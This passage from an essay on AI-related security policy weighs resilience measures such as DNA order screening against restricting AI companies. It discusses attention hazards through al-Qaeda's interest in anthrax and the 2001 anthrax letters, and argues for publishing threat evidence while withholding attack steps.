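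Neither side thinks that resilience can wait until after an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to start now on screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures all prepare for harm that has mostly not happened yet. DNA screening even restricts scientists who are not responsible for any attack, because somebody anticipates one. The restriction is light, and Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably say that it is easily justified. The two sides disagree about which defences to build, and how much each one may restrict people who have done no harm.

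They acknowledge that their preferred defences also have a weakness. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, local authorities and companies to work together, and they think the American federal government is bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting partly because a president can do it alone. If they are right about the government, many of the defences they recommend will arrive late, which makes a few extra months to build them more valuable.

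Resilience also suits some threats better than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that governments build resilience for when prevention fails, but warns that this should not excuse risks they could have prevented at the source. It was written with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. Wildavsky's method of learning from failures works only if the failures are small. Toner concedes that even a well-used delay may not be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

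### Warnings that give attackers ideas

Preparing for a threat usually means talking about it, and attackers can learn from what is said. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo to a colleague that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, an American reporter who had bought one of the group's computers in Kabul in 2001, published a translation of the memo in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

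In November 1997 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in a city the size of Washington. Nobody knows whether al-Zawahiri heard about the broadcast. But according to the 9/11 Commission, a Malaysian al-Qaeda recruit, Yazid Sufaat, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack.

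The memo is unusually direct evidence of what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, the danger that drawing attention to an idea will lead people to pursue it, even if the idea was never secret. However, the memo is one man's account of where an idea came from, and other attackers have needed no such prompting. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was already trying to make botulinum toxin in 1990.

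A warning can be worth this danger if the defence it brings about is good enough. Suppose publicity increases the number of attempts by a proportion *a*, and the resulting defence stops a proportion *e* of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The warning reduces successful attacks if:

(1 + *a*)(1 − *e*) < 1

If a warning causes attempts to rise by half, the defence must stop more than a third of all attempts to bring the harm below its original level. Attempts may also rise at once, while the defence takes years to build, so a warning can do harm at first even if it eventually saves lives.

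This favours warning early, when defenders can already start work but attackers can't yet use the idea. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 could publish fairly safely because nobody was expected to be able to make them for at least a decade. Al-Qaeda's enemies, by contrast, were drawing attention to weapons that states had made long before.

Many defences can also be built without publishing details of the threat. A government can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and expand disease monitoring without naming the pathogen it fears most. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against a list that customers never see. Security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell anyone else. Babbush and colleagues showed that researchers can prove a quantum attack exists without publishing its design.

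Voters rarely reward preparation, and they are even less likely to pay for protection against a danger that officials keep secret. Outsiders also can't check a secret warning, which was part of Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of harm, the evidence that it is serious and the cost of the defence, while withholding the steps an attacker would need.

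The people who build a defence against an attack have to know how the attack works. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had learned what he needed from the American anthrax defence programme.
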